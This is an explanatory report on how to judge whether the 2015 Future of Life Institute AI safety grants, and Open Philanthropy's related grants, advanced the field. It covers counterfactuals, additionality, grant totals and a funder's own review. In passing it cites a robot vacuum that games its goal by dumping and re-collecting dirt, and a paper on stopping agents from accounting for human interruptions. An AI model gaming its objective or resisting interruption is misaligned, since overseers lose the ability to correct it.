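# How to judge whether the first AI safety grants advanced the field

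## The first AI safety grants and why they are hard to evaluate

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to prevent serious harm as those systems become more capable. Much of it is computer science. Researchers might try to prove that a program has a desired property, find a way for a system to learn what people want from how they behave, or help a system detect situations unlike anything in its training. Others work on questions of law, economics and policy, such as who should pay when an autonomous machine injures someone, or which weapons must stay under human control. Some of the field's founders cared most about the more distant problem of systems that outperform people at nearly everything and that people can no longer correct.

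In 2014 very few people worked on AI safety for a living, and two institutes did almost all of the work. Together they spent about $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' survey of budgets, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did technical research that put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) mostly studied large strategic questions about humanity's future. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives a roughly similar figure of about $1 million a year for each institute. The AI Impacts survey left out computer scientists who worked on verification or control for other reasons, so its total covers only people who saw themselves as working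 on AI safety, not all the research that might help.

### The 2015 round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit run almost entirely by volunteers, set out to enlarge that community. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, paid for by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and credits the meeting with three results: an open letter on beneficial AI that drew more than 8,600 signatures, a document on research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University welcomed the donation on 15 January (CSER, 2015).

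The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for proposals the same month. It offered about $6 million of Musk's money for work lasting up to three years, in project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of $500,000 to $2 million. The call, published in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, excluded research with the standard aim of making AI more capable and said proposals would be rated by expected positive impact per dollar. FLI also wanted to pay for work that would "otherwise go unperformed" because the usual funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, would find it too speculative or too long-term. Evaluators can hold FLI to that standard, which is stricter than asking whether the research was good because it also requires that nobody else would have paid for it.

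The review had two stages. By 1 March, applicants for project grants sent in a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. FLI's president, Tegmark (2015), wrote in *AI grant results* that FLI had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts refereed these, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, as did about half of those who reached the second stage.

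Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a second funder that joined late. It was then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. After reading the first-round applications, its staff concluded around May that $6 million would not be enough to fund all the promising proposals. They told FLI to expect at least $1 million, attended the panel's meeting, and settled on $1,186,000. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015) dates the award to August.

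The extra money also let FLI work around a condition on Musk's donation, which had to be paid out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy explained that this made it practically impossible to spend the whole budget if the panel chose any project shorter than three years. A one-year project, for example, would draw only on the first year's $2 million. Open Philanthropy's grant covered shorter projects, and its staff persuaded some applicants to spread their budgets over more time.

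The awards varied widely in subject and size, as a selection from FLI's list shows.

| Lead researcher | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Conveying human values to AI systems that learn concepts as people do | $20,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 |
| Paul Christiano, University of California, Berkeley | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford University | Optimal transition to the AI economy | $76,318 |
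| Heather Roff, University of Denver | Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control | $136,918 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on control and responsible innovation | $180,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | Strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |

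AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received a small grant of $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this and a further $8,700 from FHI to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The largest grant went to a joint centre that would develop AI policies for governments and industry. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) gives the amount as £1 million. The centre received 22% of the listed money, more than the 18 smallest grants combined. The median grant was $125,000.

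The grants were small partly because FLI advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because so little money hardly justified writing a long proposal. Twelve of the 37 awards were below $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000.

Even the total is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute reported $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on its later programme page, but the individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. These figures differ by less than a tenth, too little to change any verdict on the round, but anyone who calculates a cost per paper should say which one they used.

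### The grants that followed

Within two years Open Philanthropy had far outspent the 2015 round. Its main AI safety grants of 2016 and 2017 were these:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | not stated |
| 29 August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | five years |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | three years |

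Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) records the first MIRI grant. Unusually, Open Philanthropy said it had strong reservations about the research it was funding. It renewed and increased its support in October 2017, according to a later Open Philanthropy grant page, largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of a single MIRI result.

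The Berkeley money funded the launch of a centre under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and had already received a grant in the 2015 round. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch on 29 August. Open Philanthropy believed Russell would not have planned to open such a centre without substantial new funding.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI technology in general, according to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). The grant bought influence as well as research, because under its terms Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

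The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept back about $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas looked most promising, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. AI Impacts noted that FLI had announced a second round by February 2017.

Open Philanthropy's four grants total $39.8 million, three quarters of which went to OpenAI. Weighting the early grants by dollars therefore means mostly judging OpenAI, while counting each grant equally means mostly judging FLI's 37 projects.

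### Concepts for judging a grant

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the funder had not made the grant. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute in 2015, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the funding cut-off. Without the extra money, FLI might have turned them all down, or it might have trimmed other grants to fund some of them. Open Philanthropy considered the second outcome plausible. Nobody observed either outcome, so an evaluator has to estimate which was more likely.

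*Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the grant. If a professor publishes four papers on a grant but would have written three of them anyway, the grant's output is four papers and its additionality is one. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects could have found money elsewhere. To the extent that they could have, the round's additionality is smaller than its output.

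*Bibliometrics* is the measurement of research by counting papers, citations, authors and acknowledgements. FLI used it when it reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round after about a year and a half. This count is easy to check and to compare with other programmes, but it doesn't show whether anyone needed the papers or whether they would have appeared without the grants.

*Expert elicitation* is a set procedure for collecting numerical judgements from knowledgeable people and combining them. An evaluator might ask twenty AI researchers, separately, for the probability that a certain line of work would exist today without its first grant, and then average the answers. In one of the 2015 projects, Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, planned to use the technique in a model of which AI safety work deserved money. Funders also record their own judgements.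 Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years the Berkeley centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among its technical advisers. This is a single forecast from an interested party, not an elicitation, but someone could later compare it with the result.

### Four recurring difficulties

Thirty-seven grants is a small sample, and these include a policy centre, a summer programme for gifted high-school students, a one-day summit on the future of work and a study of financial trading algorithms, which are hard to compare with one another. Suppose that one grant in twenty leads to something important, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. A funder who makes 37 grants should then expect about two successes, but has a 15% chance of none and an 11% chance of four or more. Two equally skilled funders could easily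 end up with opposite reputations. The rejected applicants would be a natural comparison group, but their proposals are not public because Open Philanthropy could not share them.

Results also arrive long after the award. In its estimates, AI Impacts assumed that the 2015 grantees spent nothing that year, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because university administrations take months to release funds. Experiments and papers follow the spending, and the careers of students who first encountered the subject through a grant develop later still. When Open Philanthropy joined the round, it did not expect to be able to say with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because it saw the main benefits in the field's long-term development. An evaluator who waits longer can see more of the consequences, but other funders, companies and events will also have had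 more time to produce the same ones.

Research funding tends to have *heavy-tailed returns*, meaning that a few grants produce most of the value of a funder's portfolio (all its grants in a round or programme). In its call for proposals, FLI accepted a low chance of success if the potential benefit was very high. Open Philanthropy used the same reasoning for its second grant to MIRI. On balance, its advisers' opinions left it still sceptical of MIRI's research, but it saw a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable. Funders who follow this strategy should expect most grants to disappoint, and a typical grant reveals little about the whole portfolio. If 36 of 37 grants are worth one unit each and the other is worth 100, the average is about 3.7 units; without that grant, it is one. An evaluation therefore depends on finding the exceptional grant and judging correctly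 how much of its success the money caused.

The hardest problem in evaluating the grants is that deep learning was advancing rapidly at the same time. As neural networks improved, more people would have begun to worry about their safety even without FLI's grants. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* places the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, before the grants, and the founding of OpenAI in 2015. By the end of 2016 Google DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers, by AI Impacts' estimate, and OpenAI and Google Brain had begun smaller efforts. FLI's own conference and open letter also reached many of the same researchers just before the grants did, which makes the effects hard to separate. It is therefore impossible to tell from the field's growth after 2015 what the grants achieved.

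The funded projects are weak evidence of whether the grants advanced the field. Open Philanthropy observed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps partly because strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between the two stages. This weakens the simplest case for the grants, that they led to the later safety research on neural networks, although researchers do change subjects and may bring an interest in safety with them. A more defensible claim is that the grants brought capable people into the field some years earlier than the boom would have. Testing that claim requires evidence about particular people and when they entered the field.

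Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave about $409 million for AI safety in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks, including AI, in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A wrong lesson from the $7 million round could therefore now misdirect more than fifty times that amount every year.

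## Fixing the claim, the comparison and the list of grants

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the projects from the 2015 round had made "an important impact in the AI community" within about eighteen months. Nobody can check this claim as written, because FLI did not say what kind of impact it meant or how little would have counted as failure. "The grants advanced the field" is just as vague, so an evaluator has to specify both before looking at any results. Among 37 projects there will always be some success, and an evaluator may be tempted to decide afterwards that it was the kind that mattered.

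### Five claims in one phrase

People who say that the grants advanced AI safety may mean that researchers have more useful knowledge, that more capable people work on the subject, that institutions take it more seriously, or that AI has become less dangerous. They usually also assume that the grants did not do more harm than good. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evaluator should write down what would count before reading the data.

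| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| More useful knowledge | Safety researchers outside the team use a grant's method or result in their own work | Nobody outside the team uses the results, or the papers continue work that was under way before July 2015 |
| More capable people | Researchers and students who first worked on AI safety under a grant and still do three years after it ends | Recipients who already worked on AI safety, or who left the subject when the money ran out |
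| More legitimacy and institutions | A funder, university or conference starts a lasting safety programme and names the grants as a reason | Founders of such programmes give other reasons; courses and workshops stop when the money does |
| Lower risk from AI | A developer or government adopts a technique or rule that came from a grant, and dangerous failures become rarer | No developer or government adopts anything, or the technique fails when they try it |
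| No larger harm | Capability researchers make little use of the results; rejected applicants stay interested in safety | Capability researchers are the main users; publicity leads to bad regulation; the process puts good researchers off |

A single paper can bear on several of these claims. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, one of the round's best-known papers, describes a way to stop a learning system from taking human interruptions into account when it decides what to do. The Future of Life Institute said that the paper's press coverage and its co-author at Google DeepMind had helped make worries about control mainstream, which is evidence of legitimacy. The paper added useful knowledge only if other researchers later used the method.

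The harm claim needs the same care. Stuart Russell's grant also supported a paper on a planning method that merges similar situations so that an AI system can look further ahead. FLI described this as a significant optimisation, although its call had ruled out capability research. The paper probably did little damage, but it belongs in the table's last row. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on what he wanted to fund, Christiano proposed a workable test, which is that research should advance alignment (getting AI systems to serve human interests reliably) more than it advances AI in general. A project can pass this test even if it makes AI more capable.

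An evaluator can easily credit the grants with legitimacy that came from something else. For example, FLI reported that the White House's AI reports had cited its open letters, but those letters would have existed without any grants. It is even harder to show that the grants lowered risk, because the first three claims could all be true even if the companies building AI ignored everything the grantees wrote. An evaluator may have to leave the claim about risk open.

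### One project, the whole round or the marginal dollar

Judging a single project works well for deciding whether to renew a team's grant. The evidence is concrete, and the evaluator can interview the people involved. But a single project is a poor basis for judging a funder, because the result depends almost entirely on which project the evaluator picks.

Judging the whole round weighs the failures against the successes. It also includes effects that no single project had, such as leading almost 300 teams to think about what they could contribute to AI safety. The whole round is the right unit for judging Musk's decision to fund it, since there would have been no round if he had kept his money.

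Open Philanthropy's money could only affect whether the marginal projects got funded, about eight of the 37. If the round contained one outstanding project, and it was equally likely to be any of the 37, there was a 22% chance that it was among those eight. If the panel had any skill at ranking proposals, the chance was lower. The round could therefore have been an excellent use of Musk's money even if the last million achieved very little. Donors considering adding to an existing programme should look at the marginal grants, even though they're harder to identify.

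### Before or after the fact

An evaluator can judge a grant *ex ante*, by what the funder knew at the time, or *ex post*, by what happened afterwards. Only an ex post judgement can show whether the field advanced. An ex ante judgement is fairer to the funder and more useful to anyone copying its methods, who won't know the outcome in advance either.

Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 10% chance of producing research worth $3 million and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is $300,000, so it is a good bet, but nine times out of ten an evaluator will find that it produced nothing. If the research would be worth only $500,000, the expected value would be $50,000 and the grant would be a bad bet, yet one time in ten it would look like a success. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge such decisions by their results even when those results depended on luck.

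*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once the result is known, that it was predictable all along. It now seems obvious that the round should have concentrated on neural networks. Only one of the 37 titles mentions them, Fuxin Li's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, which received $121,642, or less than 2% of the listed money. This criticism isn't pure hindsight, because Open Philanthropy noticed at the time that deep learning was under-represented. But it mentioned deep learning only as an example of a cutting-edge topic, and it was still pleased with the panel's choices.

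The losing proposals are not public, so an outsider judging the grants by what was known when they were made can tell whether the winning projects were reasonable bets, but not whether the panel picked the best proposals available.

### When to stop the clock

An early cutoff date for the evaluation keeps the grants' effects separate from those of later developments. At the end of 2016 there were few other influences to confuse them with, but most projects still had a year or two to run. The Future of Life Institute had counted 43 papers by then, and its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives 33 for 2017 alone.

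August 2018 is the natural end of the funded work, because most projects began by September 2015 and could last three years. By then, the Future of Life Institute had made a second set of grants. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists ten, worth $2 million in all, including two to Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, who also led projects in the 2015 round. If one of them published a paper in 2019, either his first or his second grant could have paid for it.

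A date ten years after the start allows time for students to become senior researchers and for neglected ideas to find a use. But the period also includes the whole AI boom, which complicates counting people. Suppose a grant drew someone into AI safety in 2016 who would otherwise have arrived in 2020. A headcount would show a gain of one person in 2018 but none in 2021, even though the field got four extra years of work. The evaluator should therefore add up researcher-years, which preserve the gain however late the count takes place.

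The cutoff date should depend on the claim. For research results, five years, until 31 August 2020, is a reasonable limit because it leaves two years for publication after the last projects ended. Claims about people and institutions need ten years, until 31 August 2025.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons as a yardstick

The best protection against hindsight is a statement of what a funder hoped for, written before the results came in. Open Philanthropy published one in August 2015, most fully in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It expected two kinds of value from its money: the output of the additional projects, and the "less tangible benefits" of supporting the first formal call for proposals in the field. Its money could pay for the additional output, but most of the less tangible benefits came from the round as a whole, which FLI would have run with $6 million anyway.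 Open Philanthropy's own contribution to those benefits was narrower, since it hoped that funding more of the good proposals would keep talented applicants from getting discouraged and giving up on safety research. An evaluator could test this by checking what the rejected applicants did next, if FLI released their names.

GiveWell also listed the research directions that Open Philanthropy found especially promising, "though with low confidence", and gave an example of each from among the winners:

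- Transparency and meta-reasoning, so that people can check how a system reached its decision: Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon, $200,000.
- Robustness to changes of context, so that a system in an unfamiliar situation either copes or recognises that it should stop: Thomas Dietterich's project at Oregon State, $200,000.
- Calibration of uncertainty, so that a system knows when to ask for help: Ermon's project at Stanford, $250,000.
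- General forecasting of how AI will affect society: AI Impacts, $49,310.

Open Philanthropy also thought that early work on how AI systems might learn human values could prove useful, and named the projects of Russell, Evans and Paul Christiano. These seven grants come to about $1.3 million, a fifth of the listed money. If Open Philanthropy had good foresight, later researchers should have made more use of them per dollar than of the other thirty. Seven grants are too few to prove much, but they were chosen before the results were known.

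Open Philanthropy named three main risks, all of which fit into the table of claims. The most serious was that the research might "simply turn out not to contribute usefully" to AI safety. It also worried that attention to the subject could provoke counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected the grant to make this less likely. Finally, it thought some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

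The statement has weaknesses as a yardstick. It gives no probabilities or deadlines, and it treats the chance of useless research as a feature of the whole field at that stage, so hardly any result could have proved it wrong. Open Philanthropy wrote it after the panel had met, so its praise for the selection is a verdict rather than a forecast. Open Philanthropy was also not a detached observer. GiveWell disclosed that one of its analysts who took part in the decision was a friend of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition. The analyst was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, on whose behalf applicants had submitted two proposals. FLI's staff reviewed the page before it appeared.

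The written record is still valuable, because memories and opinions change. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the additional projects without its grant. Its staff were less sure by the time they wrote the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

### Building the list of grants

The published totals for the round differ because they measure different things. The largest, $11 million, covers the whole programme and combines Musk's $10 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution. The Future of Life Institute (2018) confirmed that its second round also came out of Musk's original pledge. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gives about $7 million as the amount FLI "plans to award". FLI's annual reports for 2015 and 2016 both give $7.1 million, which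 is close to the money available ($6 million from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy). The 37 individual amounts add up to $6.7 million. FLI called these amounts "recommended" because the Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money in a fund and made the grants on FLI's advice.

FLI's later figure of $6.5 million may be closer to what the teams received. An evaluator can estimate the payments from FLI's annual reports, which give total spending and the share that went to research.

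| Year | FLI's total spending | Share for AI research projects | Approximate payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | 89% | $2.6 million |
| 2016 | $2.6 million | 84% | $2.2 million |
| 2017 | $2.0 million | 61% | $1.2 million |

That makes about $6.0 million by the end of 2017. Some first-round payments continued in 2018, when most of the research money went to the second round. FLI paid in yearly instalments and made later ones depend on a project's success, so some teams may not have received their full amount. The $6.7 million is the best total for most purposes because it is the only one broken down by project.

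The list also needs separate columns for the dates of award, payment and spending, because they help show which results a grant could have caused. FLI announced the awards in July 2015, and its annual reports describe most of the payments to the teams in both 2015 and 2016 as first instalments. Spending took longer. Grace, for example, expected the AI Impacts grant to cover a year of work from September 2015. FLI's list of the round's papers includes two by Evans and colleagues dated 2015. Most projects started around September, so the authors had at most a few months of grant funding before these papers appeared and had probably begun the work earlier.

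Classification is safest with categories that existed before the awards. FLI's call for proposals gave rough expectations for four areas, and sorting the 37 grants by title and abstract produces this comparison:

| Area | Expected share | Grants | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 23 | $3.81 million | 57% |
| Policy and forecasting | 20% | 5 | $1.79 million | 27% |
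| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 5 | $0.66 million | 10% |
| Education and outreach | 15% | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Some projects could fit more than one category. David Parkes's project at Harvard, which applied economic theory to groups of AI systems, counts here as computer science. Moving it to another category would lower computer science's share by three percentage points.

The computer science projects need a finer division, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) provides. *Verification* means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". *Validity* concerns how a system with such a proof can still behave badly. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, which is the problem Dietterich's project addressed, or the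 requirements ψ may be wrong. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could keep dumping out and collecting the same dirt. Projects on learning human values try to get ψ right. *Security* means preventing deliberate manipulation, and *control* means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running. Russell won a grant and Dewey helped run the competition, so this division is not independent of the grant round, but it predates the results.

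Every grant stays on the list, including those with no results. FLI's pages list papers, talks and workshops, so they omit projects that produced none of these. Open Philanthropy's 2017 update mentions projects that had made less progress than expected but does not name them. The evaluator therefore has to start with all 37 grants, search for the results of each, and write "none found" when a search finds nothing.

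### The question for the 2015 round

This report asks whether the 37 grants that FLI announced on 1 July 2015, at a listed cost of $6,704,830, advanced AI safety beyond what would have happened if FLI had held its conference and published its open letter but made no grants. The grants pass the knowledge test if, by 31 August 2020, safety researchers outside the funded teams had used results from at least two of them, and those results would probably have taken at least two years longer to appear without the money. They pass the people test if, by 31 August 2025, they had added more than 67 researcher-years of AI safety work, which is what the same sum would have bought directly at an assumed $100,000 a year. The round advanced the field if it passes either test and the harms in the table of claims do not outweigh the gain. Greater legitimacy counts only as supporting evidence, because the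 conference and the letter could also have produced it. The report judges separately whether the grants lowered the risk from AI, and that verdict may be "unknown".

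## Reading the funder's own review

Open Philanthropy published its own review of the round in April 2017, long before anyone could judge the grants by their results. The projects had been running for about a year and a half, so those with three years of funding were only halfway through.

Open Philanthropy asked four questions. The first was whether it had taken part in the competition in the ways it expected, and what difference that made. The second was whether the round had brought the benefits it hoped for, especially growth of the field, and how good the best, average and marginal projects were. The third was which projects its own money had paid for, and how they were doing. The fourth was what it had learned. It did not give the round an overall grade, because it saw the grant mainly as a way to develop the field and found that hard to measure.

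The page has no byline, but most of its judgements come from Howie Lempel and Daniel Dewey. Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for the competition. Dewey had helped FLI run it, and had since become the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for grants on AI risk. They read the first-year reports of the eight or so marginal projects and looked briefly at the policy projects. They repeated FLI's counts of the papers and workshops from the whole round. They said they hadn't evaluated the projects in depth.

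### How the reviewers sorted the projects

The reviewers put projects into five groups, mostly without naming the projects. One group contains projects from the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Another contains two grants for training in clear reasoning, to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and its summer programme, SPARC.

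| Group | Projects | Reviewers' opinion | Would they have happened without the round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field growth | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | Not stated |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them itself | Somewhat likely for at least some |
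| Effective altruism community | 8 | Some minor benefit from association with the other projects | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| Rationality training | 2 | Likely to be valuable | Not stated |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, so the reviewers left out at least eight, and more if they counted any project twice. Owen Cotton-Barratt's project at the Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, was also about strategy.

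The missing projects were probably not among the best. A project outside policy, rationality training and effective altruism entered the second group only if the reviewers thought it both promising enough to fund and unlikely to have happened otherwise. So most of the missing projects were probably academic ones that did not meet one of these conditions, unless the reviewers had no opinion of them.

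The nine projects in the second group are the only ones that the reviewers explicitly judged both worth funding and unlikely to have happened anyway. They make up about a quarter of the round, or 35% with the four projects in the first group. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had been very pleased with the panel's choices. That opinion doesn't necessarily conflict with the reviewers' judgments, because a funder can approve of a varied set of projects without wanting to pay for each one.

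Counting projects also hides how much money each group received. The largest grant, $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom's centre, funded policy work. If the reviewers put it in the policy group, which they viewed least favourably, that group received more than a fifth of the listed money.

### Relabelled research

The most important lesson Open Philanthropy drew was to worry somewhat more about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It didn't say how many of the 37 projects it suspected of this.

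Suppose a university group publishes six papers a year on general methods for reasoning from uncertain evidence. It wins a safety grant, adds a paragraph about safety to each introduction, and keeps publishing at the same rate. An evaluator who counts papers will credit the grant with six safety papers a year, although the field has gained almost nothing.

The reviewers were concerned that funding the effective altruism projects meant paying for real safety research that would have happened anyway. Relabelling is a different problem. In both cases the grant does little to change what research gets done, but a funder needs different safeguards. It can ask committed safety researchers what they would do without the grant. To detect relabelling, it needs someone who knows the subject well enough to tell whether the proposed work addresses a safety problem.

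The Future of Life Institute had tried to guard against both. It said in its call for proposals that its money should "complement, not supplement" conventional funding. Finalists had to explain how the work fitted into their current research and list all their current and pending funding. Their answers would be excellent evidence on whether relabelling occurred, but the public can't read the proposals.

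Outsiders can at least check publication dates. FLI's list of the round's publications includes a technical report from 2013, two years before the first grants, and five papers from the main programme of a large AI conference in February 2016. Most projects began around September 2015, which left about five months for research, writing and peer review, so work on the five papers probably started before the money arrived.

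Starting before the grant doesn't prove that work was relabelled, however. Owain Evans and his colleagues had probably also begun their 2015 papers before the grant, but those papers were plainly safety research. They were about how a machine could learn what people want when people make mistakes and act inconsistently. The dates cast doubt on whether the grant caused the papers, but not on whether they belonged in the programme.

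The funder's descriptions don't settle whether the grants advanced the field, either. In its 2016 annual report, the Future of Life Institute explained in a note why each paper was relevant. It described one paper on classification, for example, as "potentially enabling a wider range of verification techniques". A sympathetic reader could say the same of much of computer science. It would be more convincing if a team had taken up a question it had never worked on before and kept working on it after the grant ended.

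Relabelling can still do some good. When a respected professor describes ordinary research as safety research, colleagues may find the subject less eccentric, and students may ask about it. But this adds legitimacy without adding knowledge, and a funder could probably achieve the same effect for less money by running a workshop.

### Small budgets and yearly instalments

Many of the projects ran for three years and received an average of around $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised, because it expected a single graduate student to cost more, and it planned to find out why.

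FLI told finalists that smaller proposals were more likely to win, which probably explains much of it. The call for proposals had also encouraged tight budgets, and it capped overheads (the share a university takes for its general costs) at 15%. The cap left more of each grant for research, but $60,000 a year still wouldn't pay for a new student to work full-time on safety.

The reviewers didn't connect the small budgets with relabelling, but the two are probably linked. A professor who can't afford to hire anyone will tend to spend the money on people already in the group, who have their own projects. Changing direction takes a lot of work, and these grants often paid for only part of one person's time.

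Hiring was harder still because FLI issued most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, a result of the way Musk's money arrived. Some grantees had told Open Philanthropy about this difficulty, and Dewey had seen it while helping to administer the grants. The reviewers concluded that true multi-year grants would make it easier to plan research and hiring and to get university approval for both. They called this a minor lesson that didn't noticeably change their view of the round. It matters more if the aim is to bring new people into a field, since few students would choose a three-year project with only one year of guaranteed funding.

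### The cost in staff time

Lempel believed that the benefits of taking part were worth the $1.186 million Open Philanthropy contributed, but he was less confident that they were worth the substantial time he spent.

In that time, Lempel helped design the final budgets, and the reviewers thought about ten projects would probably have lost some value without this work. He also told FLI what applicants found confusing or worrying, such as the rules on overheads and the make-up of the review panel. But he could have spent the same months finding and investigating other grants, and calculations of cost per paper or per researcher leave this out.

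The problem continued as Open Philanthropy grew. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research there, later wrote in an online discussion that a shortage of grantmaking capacity had held back its funding in that area. When staff time is that scarce, a competition that takes months of an experienced grantmaker's time can be a poor choice even if the money is well spent.

### How far to trust the review

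The review's most favourable judgement is that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It came from Dewey, who had helped run the competition that chose them. Lempel was assessing a grant he had worked on.

The reviewers also had to assess their own advisers. They thought Dario Amodei, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, had been a useful member of the review panel, partly because four proposals he had helped through the first stage went on to win grants. But he sat on the panel that approved them, so this is weak evidence. They also praised a workshop by Jacob Steinhardt and disclosed that he was one of their technical advisers. They didn't mention that he was also the lead on the SPARC grant, which they thought likely to be valuable. His name appears beside it in the Future of Life Institute's list of awards.

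FLI's staff read the review before publication. This seems to have been routine, since Open Philanthropy let FLI do the same with the page for a later grant. Advance reading helps to catch factual errors, but it may discourage blunt criticism. FLI had also read Open Philanthropy's 2015 account of the grant in advance, and Open Philanthropy still complained there that significantly fewer first-round proposals were very strong than FLI's information had implied. It blamed the tension between FLI's roles as a partner in choosing projects and an organisation asking for money.

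The same tension affects the progress reports the reviewers relied on. Research teams wrote them for FLI, which decided whether to pay the next instalment, and FLI had reason to keep Open Philanthropy happy. These incentives could have made the overall picture too positive even if nobody lied.

Not naming most projects weakens the review more than any of these conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy reasonably wanted to avoid harming projects' reputations based on rough impressions, but outsiders can't check whether the four favoured projects did more for the field than the rest. The projects it singled out in 2015, such as those led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, are a better test of its foresight, even though it knew less about them then. A funder that wants to protect its grantees could record its ratings privately and publish them ten years later.

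However, Open Philanthropy had seen evidence that outsiders lack, including the rejected proposals and the panel's written reports. It also reported things that didn't flatter it. Besides Lempel's doubt about his time, the reviewers thought that Open Philanthropy's money had probably added relatively little to the round's wider benefits, because FLI would have held the competition anyway. These admissions are more credible than the praise, since the reviewers had no obvious reason to invent them.

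The reviewers made little use of their best evidence. They could have compared the projects just above the funding line with those just below it, and reported the result without naming anyone, but they gave their impressions of the winners instead. Their account is quite good evidence of how the competition worked, but it is only an informed guess about whether the grants made a difference. It also came too early to show whether other researchers would use the results.

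### Later reviews

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it said it intended to write publicly about the projects' progress and to track their publications and presentations. It published its review in April 2017, when many of the projects still had more than a year to run. Neither Open Philanthropy nor FLI appears to have published a later review of the same grants.

FLI's page for the programme lists publications, talks and workshops, mostly from 2015 and 2016, but doesn't assess them. FLI had another chance to assess the first round in July 2018, when it announced its next grants. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) quotes FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna as saying that the first round had covered a diverse set of topics and supported over 40 papers. The new round focused more narrowly on AI systems with abilities as broad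 as a person's. FLI presumably chose this focus because of what it had learned from the first round, but it doesn't seem to have published its reasons.

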